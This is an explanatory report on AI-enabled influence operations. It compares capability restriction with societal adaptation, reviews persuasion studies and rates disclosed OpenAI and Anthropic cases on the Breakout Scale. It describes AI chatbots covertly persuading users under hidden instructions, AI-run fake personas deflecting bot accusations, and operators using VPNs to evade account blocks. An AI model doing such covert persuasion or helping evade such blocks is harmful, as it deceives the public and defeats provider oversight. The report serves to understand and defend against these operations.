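# Societal adaptation and capability restriction as responses to AI-enabled influence operations

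## Influence operations and the two kinds of response

An influence operation is a deceptive, organised attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and firms for hire run them. The practice is much older than generative AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had made HIV in a laboratory. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans still believed it. They also note that Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations, from dozens of countries, after 2016. Many operators now use AI to write posts, create images and manage accounts.

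The two broad responses to AI-enabled influence operations are capability restriction and societal adaptation. Capability restriction limits what AI models can or will do, or who can use them. For example, a developer might ban a customer or train a model to refuse certain requests. Societal adaptation tries to reduce the harm from AI capabilities without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Examples include teaching people to recognise manipulation and having newsrooms check who really wrote a report before quoting it.

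### What counts as an influence operation

Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations as attempts to shape an audience's opinions by hidden or deceptive means, regardless of who sends the message or whether it is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly defines them as deceptive attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them".

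Misinformation is false content, including content that people pass on in good faith. Researchers call it disinformation when someone spreads it on purpose, a distinction made in a compendium for investigators by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). A man who forwards a bogus cure to his family is spreading misinformation but isn't running an influence operation, and an operation can consist largely of true statements. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users, probably staff of a private Chinese technology company with provincial-government clients, who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. Their posts on X appeared alongside links to genuine news stories. Americans were already having a legitimate debate about data centres and electricity prices; the posts were deceptive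 because the users lied about who they were.

Open political persuasion can be slanted or even false, but its source is identified. A reader who sees a party's logo on a leaflet, or a foreign government's name on a broadcast, can discount the message accordingly. An influence operation prevents this by hiding its source, which is not necessarily illegal. The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) calls foreign information manipulation a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour".

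Operators sometimes have aims other than persuasion. Goldstein and colleagues list two: to activate people who already hold a belief, and to distract an audience from an unwelcome story by filling its feeds with other content. An operation may also leave people doubting genuine sources, even if nobody believes its message.

### One operation, from plan to belief

A government might hire a marketing firm to persuade voters in a neighbouring country to reject a defence treaty. The firm would pick an audience, such as older people in port towns, and a message that might persuade them: the treaty will push up electricity bills. It would also have to choose who appears to be speaking, since this audience wouldn't accept the message from a foreign ministry.

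The staff set up a website for an invented research institute. They fill it with articles copied from real scholars and add a few reports of their own opposing the treaty. An AI model turns each report into thirty short posts in the neighbour's language and removes phrasing that sounds foreign. Accounts posing as retired dockers and nurses publish the posts on several platforms, mixed with everyday pictures of dogs and dinners, and reply to one another to make the conversation look busy.

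At this point the operation may have no real audience. It gains one when a woman who runs a genuine community group shares one of the posts and a local paper, seeing the interest, quotes the institute. People now encounter the claim through a source they trust. One reader who had no view on the treaty comes to believe it will cost her money. She may vote on that belief, repeat it to her family, or forget it within days.

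Most of these elements have appeared in real operations, though a reader's change of mind is hard to document. In the Russian case, operators used ChatGPT to promote a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute and told the model to hide signs that they were Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI also describes work reports in which the Chinese operators recommended believable daily-life personas and exchanges between accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different tasks.

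### Where each response acts

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, break the path from an AI system to its harms into five links:

1. Development: someone builds an AI capability or system.
2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm.
4. Initial harm: that use leads to a first harmful event. In a case of deliberate misuse, this is the first success of the user's plan.
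5. Impact: further damage follows from the event.

Bernardi and colleagues use election manipulation as a worked example. The use is creating synthetic media, such as a fake recording of a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters hold false views about the election that they would not otherwise have held. Bernardi and colleagues include mistakes about when and where to vote, as well as cases where someone manipulates voters into weighing the candidates differently than they otherwise would. The impact may be that the result departs from what voters wanted and that trust in elections falls. Politicians may also gain what scholars call the liar's dividend, the chance to dismiss real evidence against them as fake.

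Measures at the first two links, development and diffusion, change the capability or its availability. Bernardi and colleagues call these measures capability-modifying interventions, and most of them are capability restrictions. At the development link, a company can decline to build a system, or train it to refuse harmful requests and withstand jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model out of its safeguards). At the diffusion link, the company can release a model in stages, or keep it on its own servers and remove customers who break the rules.

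Adaptation acts at the other three links, and each has its own type of measure:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or more costly. A government can criminalise election interference, and a platform can demand proof that a new account belongs to a human being. Punishment comes after the offence, but Bernardi and colleagues count it here because the threat of it works beforehand.
- Defence assumes that the use goes ahead and lowers the chance that it succeeds. Their examples include public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content, and Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X.
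- Remedy assumes that voters have already been deceived and limits what follows. Officials can hold a transparent investigation or, in an extreme case, run the election again, as has happened in Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia.

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and make no claim about how well any of them works.

Bernardi and colleagues compare the two kinds of response to mitigation and adaptation in climate policy. Mitigation tackles the risk at its source by reducing net carbon dioxide emissions, while adaptation adjusts society to the warming that happens anyway. Governments and investors pay for both, and the OECD puts adaptation's share of climate finance at 27%. The comparison is useful because it shows that societies can pursue both responses at once. It is weaker because the routes from AI to harm are often far more indirect and unpredictable than those in climate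 change, as Bernardi and colleagues note, and because influence operators study the defences and change their methods.

An earlier scheme by Goldstein and colleagues, which draws on a workshop of 30 experts in October 2021, starts from what a propagandist needs to run an operation with a language model: a capable model, reliable access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience open to influence. They match each need to a stage at which defenders can intervene: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. They call measures at every stage "mitigations", a wider use of the word than in climate policy. They assess fourteen measures for technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and impact, and conclude that none does well on all four criteria.

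The two schemes agree on the early stages but differ on what happens once an operator has a model. Posting and pick-up form a whole stage in the 2023 scheme. In the 2024 chain they have no link of their own and fall somewhere between use and initial harm, although the imagined operation would have failed without them. But Goldstein and colleagues expressly leave out deterrence and anything that limits harm after beliefs have changed, which Bernardi and colleagues cover as avoidance and remedy.

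| Measure | Link or type in the 2024 chain | Stage in the 2023 scheme | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into a model | Development | Model construction | Restriction |
| Filters on prompts and outputs | Diffusion | Model access | Restriction |
| Account bans, regional blocks, identity checks by AI companies | Diffusion | Model access | Restriction |
| Keeping a model's weights private | Diffusion | Model access | Restriction |
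| Watermarks in AI output | Development or diffusion, then defence | Model construction, then content dissemination | Straddles the line |
| Provenance records | Diffusion or defence | Content dissemination | Mainly adaptation |
| Labels on AI content | Defence | Content dissemination | Adaptation |
| Proof of personhood on platforms | Avoidance | Content dissemination | Adaptation |
| Removal of fake accounts by platforms | Defence | Content dissemination | Adaptation |
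| Source checks by newsrooms | Defence | Content dissemination | Adaptation |
| Prebunking and media literacy teaching | Defence | Belief formation | Adaptation |
| AI-assisted correction | Defence | Belief formation | Adaptation |
| Criminal penalties | Avoidance | Outside the scheme | Adaptation |
| Election investigations and reruns | Remedy | Outside the scheme | Adaptation |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. Neither work treats prebunking (warning people about a false claim or a manipulation technique before they encounter it) as a separate measure, but it belongs with defence and belief formation. Refusals are also hard to place, because some come from a model's training and others from a filter the company runs around the model.

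Watermarks are the hardest measure to classify as either capability restriction or adaptation. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI output that software can detect. The developer has to add it, so it looks like a change to the model, and Bernardi and colleagues list detectable outputs under development and watermarking under diffusion. But a watermark does not stop the model from writing propaganda. It reduces harm only if a platform or a reader later checks for it and acts on the result, which is defence. Provenance records are hard to classify for a similar reason. They are signed data attached to a file that show where it came from and how it was edited. An AI company can attach them to its model's output, but a camera maker can also attach them to genuine photographs, with no AI model involved.

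The initial harm in the election example is mostly false belief, but an influence operation can also use true statements from an invented speaker. Goldstein and colleagues point out that most successful operations build on a kernel of truth, and that a model that never lied could still produce slanted text. Fact-checking would miss much of that, but a measure that exposes the speaker might catch it.

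### Rating how far an operation spread

Investigators need some way to say whether an operation got anywhere, and the one that OpenAI uses in its reports is the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, an investigator of influence operations, published it with the Brookings Institution in 2020 and set it out again in the compendium by Jackson and colleagues. The rating depends on how many platforms carry the content and how many communities see it. A community here is a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. Platforms include newspapers and the public statements of celebrities as well as social media. There are six categories:

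- Category One: the operation stays on one platform and in one community. Nimmo's example is a network of automated Twitter accounts that only retweet each other. A page with thousands of followers also belongs here if they already agree with it and nobody else sees the posts.
- Category Two: the content appears on several platforms without leaving its original community, or reaches several communities on a single platform. A Russian operation known as Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, and typically got no engagement from real users.
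- Category Three: the content is on several platforms, and several communities on each of them share it. Nimmo regards this as a possible tipping point, because journalists may soon notice.
- Category Four: mainstream media repeat the material uncritically. In 2017 the Los Angeles Times illustrated a story about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets, both from accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency.
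- Category Five: a celebrity or leading politician amplifies it. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, did so in 2019 when he presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online.
- Category Six: the operation causes a direct effect in the real world, in policy or in diplomacy, or poses a credible risk of one. Pakistan's government once summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by an operation called Indian Chronicles.

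A long campaign's rating can rise and fall. Nimmo compares this to the gusts and lulls of a windstorm, and describes Secondary Infektion as mainly a Category Two operation with one leap to Category Five. Investigators can also use the rating to decide how to respond. They may do better to keep watching a Category One operation, since publicity could give it the audience it lacks, but they should probably expose one that has reached Category Five immediately.

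The scale rates how widely an operation spreads. Nimmo writes of "potential impact" and says that measuring actual impact would take later analysis of much larger data sets. By his reasoning, an operation that nobody sees has failed, but wide exposure alone does not make an operation successful. Category Six does register real events, but an investigator can learn little about what the public believes from the summoning of an ambassador.

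An influence operation can reach many people without persuading them. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that compared people who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts with people who had not. It found no substantial effects on their political attitudes or engagement. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, the think tank of the French business school SKEMA, sets the stricter standard that analysts should measure what people did against what they would probably have done without the operation. The Breakout Scale does not require this comparison, so investigators can apply it within days, using incomplete data.

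The scale can also understate an operation's influence. The 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral and works less well for those that do not need wide exposure. It quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which reached a similar view in April 2025 after finding a commercial service that used fake personas to promote clients' political narratives. Anthropic called for additional measures suited to operations that build relationships and become part of communities. For example, a fake persona that spent months befriending forty members of a local party branch might change several votes at a selection meeting. The operation might still stay in Category One unless someone traced the meeting's result back to the persona.

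## What AI adds to an influence operation

Influence operations long predate AI, so capability restriction can prevent at most the extra harm that AI makes possible. Societal adaptation can also reduce the harm from operations that rely on human labour alone. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) calls the extra harm from AI "uplift" and judges it by speed, scale and depth.

AI could help an operator in three ways: by making content more persuasive, producing more of it, and coordinating many accounts better. Researchers have studied persuasion most thoroughly, in experiments with tens of thousands of people, but mostly under conditions that no operator has. The evidence on volume and coordination comes from a few real operations and provides little information about how they affected people's beliefs.

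### Persuasive content

In December 2021, about a year before the release of ChatGPT, a language model could already write propaganda nearly as persuasive as articles from real covert campaigns. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) collected six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to such campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, then surveyed 8,221 American adults. Among people who read no article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the original article's main claim, for example that Western sanctions had led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the original propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version.

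After a reader discarded two of the 18 GPT-3 articles for missing the point, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. With a better-written prompt and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%. That figure overstates what an operator could expect, because the researchers picked the best articles by their survey results, which an operator would not normally have. On this evidence, GPT-3 could save propagandists work, but it did not make each article much more convincing.

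Later experiments tested conversations instead of articles, and here AI does seem to add persuasive power. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid 76,977 British adults to discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

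The researchers varied four things that might make a model more persuasive:

- Size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of general text. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also built a second model to predict which reply would most change a user's mind. At each turn the persuading model produced at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.
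- Instructions. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's own moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.
- Personalisation. Information about the user's views and background added less than half a point.

Most of these gains seem to come from the number of factual claims the model makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with a rise of about 0.3 points in persuasion. Personalisation mattered far less, though it had worried many researchers.

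The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, according to an AI checker that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

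The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the experiments, says, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." An operator could therefore get most of the benefit from true but one-sided claims.

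Conversations also move people's choice of candidate, which is usually harder to shift than a view on policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the three national elections, they randomly assigned people to a short chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The effects were larger than researchers typically find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might not carry over to real political settings.

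A stricter test compares AI with skilled people, since a well-funded operator could hire them instead. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited professional canvassers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

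The AI had an advantage because it wrote more text in less time. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It also lost its lead over the debaters, whom the researchers had by then coached with the AI's own replies.

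This result matters for influence operations because a fake persona has to pass for a human. An AI posing as a retired nurse would quickly give itself away if it answered a neighbour's question within a second, at the length of a newspaper column. Ordinary comments and posts are short in any case. So an operator who hides the AI behind a persona probably gives up much of what made it more persuasive than a person.

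The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operation run days before a vote would not need a lasting effect, but one meant to turn a population against an alliance over several years would have to keep talking to people.

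Influence over attitudes doesn't guarantee influence over behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing real petitions. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that the fact-heavy conversations that best change attitudes do less well at getting people to act politically. Their own model, however, used facts about what a donation would achieve to raise far more money for a charity than professional canvassers could, though participants were only deciding how much of a £1 bonus to give away, minutes after the chat.

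### From a paid chat to a passing post

Participants in these experiments were paid to converse with an AI, and they had to read what it wrote to answer it. Someone scrolling through a feed can skip a post or stop reading after the first sentence.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in splitting persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message before she can accept it. Paid experiments guarantee that people receive the message, so they measure only acceptance.

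Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a political chatbot. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, fewer than 1% wrote at least two messages in a conversation. In survey experiments with 10,417 people, where participation was not a problem, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos.

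From these figures they estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how they allowed for real-world inattention. They cut the videos' measured effect to 1% of its size, the lowest figure that any of 12 experts gave them, and left the chatbots' effect unchanged. With the experts' median figure of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbots.

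The best evidence on persuasion in everyday use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they gave one group's chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

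Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted support by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about 1, an estimate the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

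Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But Velez and colleagues estimate that even the users who received a persuasive message moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets exposes users to less persuasion than a sustained argument would. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it.

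The experiment is a limited guide to influence operations because it tested the case of a company secretly steering its own chatbot, whereas an operator usually works through fake accounts on someone else's platform. A stranger's post probably gets less attention than an answer the reader asked for, which would make its effect smaller still. But the post may seem to come from a neighbour or a fellow party member, and hundreds of accounts can repeat it. Operators need volume and coordination to exploit these advantages.

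### Volume

Before generative AI, producing large volumes of content required a large staff. At the height of its work on the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week with a team of 400, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet, offers an unusually clear before-and-after comparison. Its journalists were fictional. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From 20 September they used GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) dates the change using some of the model's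 notes, which the operators accidentally published. One note described the article's cynical tone towards the American government and NATO. In others, the model scored news stories for importance, presumably to help the operators choose which ones to use.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in the busier part of the earlier period. They used that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated AI's effect. They could not rule out other changes inside the operation at the same time, so AI may not account for the whole increase.

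The content also became more varied. Wack and colleagues measured this with entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the weight of topic i in an article and the sum runs over 28 topics. An article on one topic scores zero, and one that covers several more evenly scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that a typical article mixed more topics, which is only indirect evidence about the range of the site as a whole. The change in sources is stronger evidence. With AI, the operators could take stories from Fox News, or translate Russian state media, and give each one the slant they wanted, instead of having to find articles that already had it. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones.

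Most of this output was background news that helped the site look genuine. The operation's more important work was to plant over a dozen invented stories, such as a claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated that story on social media, including members of the United States Congress. AI helped the operators make the site more convincing, but the rise in output doesn't show that AI helped the yacht story reach more people.

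Copying was already quick, so AI's more valuable contribution may have been original wording. Anyone could trace an older, copied DC Weekly article to its source by searching for a sentence from it. Searching for a rewritten sentence found nothing, so Wack and colleagues had to match articles by their facts, quotations and pictures. The site was also easy to replace. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, near-identical sites posing as newspapers in other American cities soon appeared.

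Rewording can also help on social media. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes "CopyPasta" campaigns, which exploit this effect by posting one message repeatedly. With AI, an operator can give every account its own version of the message. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues point out that varied wording looks more like the views of real people and is harder to detect. But Orchinik and colleagues found in 2024 that the illusory truth effect disappears when people don't trust the source, so an operator still needs accounts that people find credible.

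### Coordination

Running credible accounts takes work, because each persona needs a consistent history and voice and has to react to other people at plausible moments. The commercial service that Anthropic reported in April 2025 used Claude for much of this work. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, reports that the service ran about 100 personas on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Anthropic identified at least four campaigns, which promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, criticised European regulation, and supported particular politicians in Albania and Kenya. Anthropic could not establish who was behind the campaigns but considered them consistent with the work of states.

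The operators kept a structured file on each persona, with its attributes, its past interactions and the political themes it was supposed to push. They used Claude to decide whether an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the persona's politics. For comments, Claude wrote the text in the persona's voice and native language. It also wrote prompts for image generators. The operators' instructions were to respond with humour or sarcasm when other users accused an account of being a bot.

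Earlier operators had used AI to write posts, and this service also used it to manage its accounts. A human supervisor can manage a few accounts carefully, but would struggle to read the feeds of 100 personas and keep each one in character. The service seems to have sought a lasting presence rather than viral posts. Its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though an interaction could be as little as a like.

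Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), expect operators to go much further by using "swarms", groups of AI agents that persist over time, work across platforms, and coordinate among themselves without step-by-step human direction. A swarm could join online communities, learn how their members talk, and adjust its behaviour to whatever works.

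Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about what they call "synthetic consensus". A person who sees many apparently unrelated people agree tends to treat their agreement as independent evidence. If one operator controls all of them, the evidence is worthless, but the person can't easily tell. In a passage that Newton (2026) quotes, Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms planting a story in separate communities and then amplifying it until it looks like a grassroots view. They also warn of coordinated harassment and of "LLM grooming", in which operators fill the web with text for future language models to learn from.

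Parts of this forecast have already happened. The 2025 service ran lasting personas on two platforms and used a model to decide how they engaged with real users. But its operators appear to have set the personas and political themes, and the published account does not describe agents that planned a campaign together or revised their strategy as they learned what worked. The service also had only about 100 personas, far fewer than the thousands a swarm might control. Later models are much better at long tasks with little supervision, so the technical obstacles have probably shrunk. Whether a swarm could produce a consensus that real people believe in depends on the people as much as on the software.

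Sceptics doubt that AI will move elections much, because mass persuasion is hard by any method. Voters come to an election with party loyalties and group identities that often go back to early life. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, and their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in American general elections was zero. Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that a campaign showing 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months had minimal effect. Cheaper content doesn't make voters easier to persuade, and it has to compete with everything already in their feeds. The sceptics add that the AI-driven upheaval many experts predicted for the elections of 2024, when nearly half the world's population could vote, did not happen. In their view, politicians' own willingness to lie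 mattered more than AI.

The field experiment by Velez and colleagues strengthens the sceptics' case. They chose basic income because few Americans hold firm views on it, and gave the chatbot every reasonable chance to raise the subject, yet opinions moved little. They add that an effect of this size could matter in a close election. The 2024 record is weaker evidence, because operators then had much less capable models and an election can go as expected even if an operation shifted some votes.

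The sceptics' evidence also covers only part of what Schroeder and colleagues fear. Harassment can drive a journalist or a local candidate out of public life without persuading any voters. The advertising studies and chatbot experiments measured the effect of messages from a campaign or a chatbot. None placed people in a group where dozens of invented members agreed with one another, so they don't show how far a manufactured consensus would sway the real members' opinions.

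## How far the operations caught by AI companies reached

Unlike social media platforms, companies that run AI models can see what an operator asked a model to do, which sometimes includes the plans and progress reports behind a campaign. When OpenAI or Anthropic catches an influence operation, its investigators ban the accounts, search the web for text the model produced, and check how many people viewed or shared it. They often then rate the operation on the Breakout Scale.

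In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations and rated none of them above Category Two. Some later operations scored much higher. The table lists 13 operations that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed and rated in 2025 and 2026. Most of them come from three reports published in 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) in September, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October.

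| Operation | Disclosed by | Origin | Use of AI | Where content appeared | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored Discontent | OpenAI, February 2025 | China | Articles criticising the United States; posts against a Chinese dissident | Latin American news outlets, social media | 4 |
| Vague Focus | OpenAI, June 2025 | China | Posts for a supposed news outlet; covert approaches to individuals | X and other platforms | Low 2 (public part only) |
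| Trolling Stone | OpenAI, February 2026 | Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Argentinian news sites, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Medium | Low 4 |
| No Bell | OpenAI, February 2026 | Probably Russia | Articles and posts praising Russia and criticising the West | African news sites, Facebook | Low 4 |
| Fish Food | OpenAI, February 2026 | Probably Russia | Batches of posts and comments | X, Telegram | High 3 |
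| Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI, June 2026 | China | Comments and images blaming data centres for power bills | Mainly X | 1 |
| Tech and Tariffs | OpenAI, June 2026 | China | Comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs | X | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI, August 2026 | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack, Telegram | Low 3 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic, September 2026 | Company in Istanbul | Software for running fake accounts; rewritten news | X, YouTube, an invented news site | 2 |
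| Iranian state-aligned accounts | Anthropic, September 2026 | Iran | Campaign plans, personas and multilingual content | Iranian messaging platforms and others | 3 |
| Pro-Awami League fake news | Anthropic, September 2026 | Bangladesh | Invented news stories and prompts for images | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
| Dark Clark | OpenAI, October 2026 | Russia | Mostly reports to superiors; some forged documents and scripts | Peruvian and Polish press | 5 |
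| Bogus Bylines | OpenAI, October 2026 | Iran | Articles, pitches to editors, comments | About a dozen online outlets, social media | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

All five operations that reached Category Four or Five got material into news outlets they did not control. The companies did not report this for the other eight.

The categories are not exact, and the two companies seem to apply them differently. Category Three requires several communities on several platforms. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation there because matching videos appeared on several channels across three platforms, although it found no evidence that they spread beyond those channels. It put the Iranian accounts there because channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried their content, but those channels' followers presumably agreed with it already. By Nimmo's definitions, both operations look closer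 to Category Two. OpenAI's June ratings are also slightly unclear, because the company writes that the data-centre comments appeared on multiple platforms but rates the activity as confined to one. CyberScoop reported the ratings of the two June campaigns as 1 and 2.

### Dark Clark

AI seems to have contributed little to the reach of the operation with the highest rating, which OpenAI named Dark Clark after one of the operation's fake personas. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes operators who wrote to the model in Russian and used virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also tried to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia.

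The Category Five rating comes from a hoax in Peru. The operators said that in May 2026 they created an email address that appeared to belong to Lima's regional education authority, and used it to tell schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, who led a drive for Ukrainian independence before and during the Second World War. Ukrainian nationalists admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs.

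The Peruvian outlet Extra reported that one such event took place, and the story then reached the Polish press. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament reacted by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera.

This coverage was apparently right about its central fact, that a school in Peru held an event featuring Bandera, but the operators had hidden who asked for it. A journalist who checked only whether the event took place would have found nothing wrong, and readers could easily conclude that Ukraine was promoting Bandera to Peruvian children.

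The operators also ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Using a persona named Mia Clark, they hired, paid and directed local researchers, who OpenAI believes did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many of which contained original research. The International Burke Institute, by contrast, had copied almost all of the articles that OpenAI checked. A centre with real staff and publications is probably harder to expose, and its name could later make a false claim more credible.

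The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write up this activity for an unidentified superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They did sometimes use it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. But the hoax in Lima needed only a plausible email, which any competent forger could have written. Losing ChatGPT would have been somewhat inconvenient for these operators, but using it hurt them more, because their reports helped OpenAI catch them, as Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR.

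### Bogus Bylines

AI was more useful to the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in the same report. Its operators invented seven journalists, whom The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes as Western personas. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran conflict and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI suspects that a commercial firm ran the operation for a client, but could not identify the firm.

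OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. Most were small or medium-sized publications on international affairs, though one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

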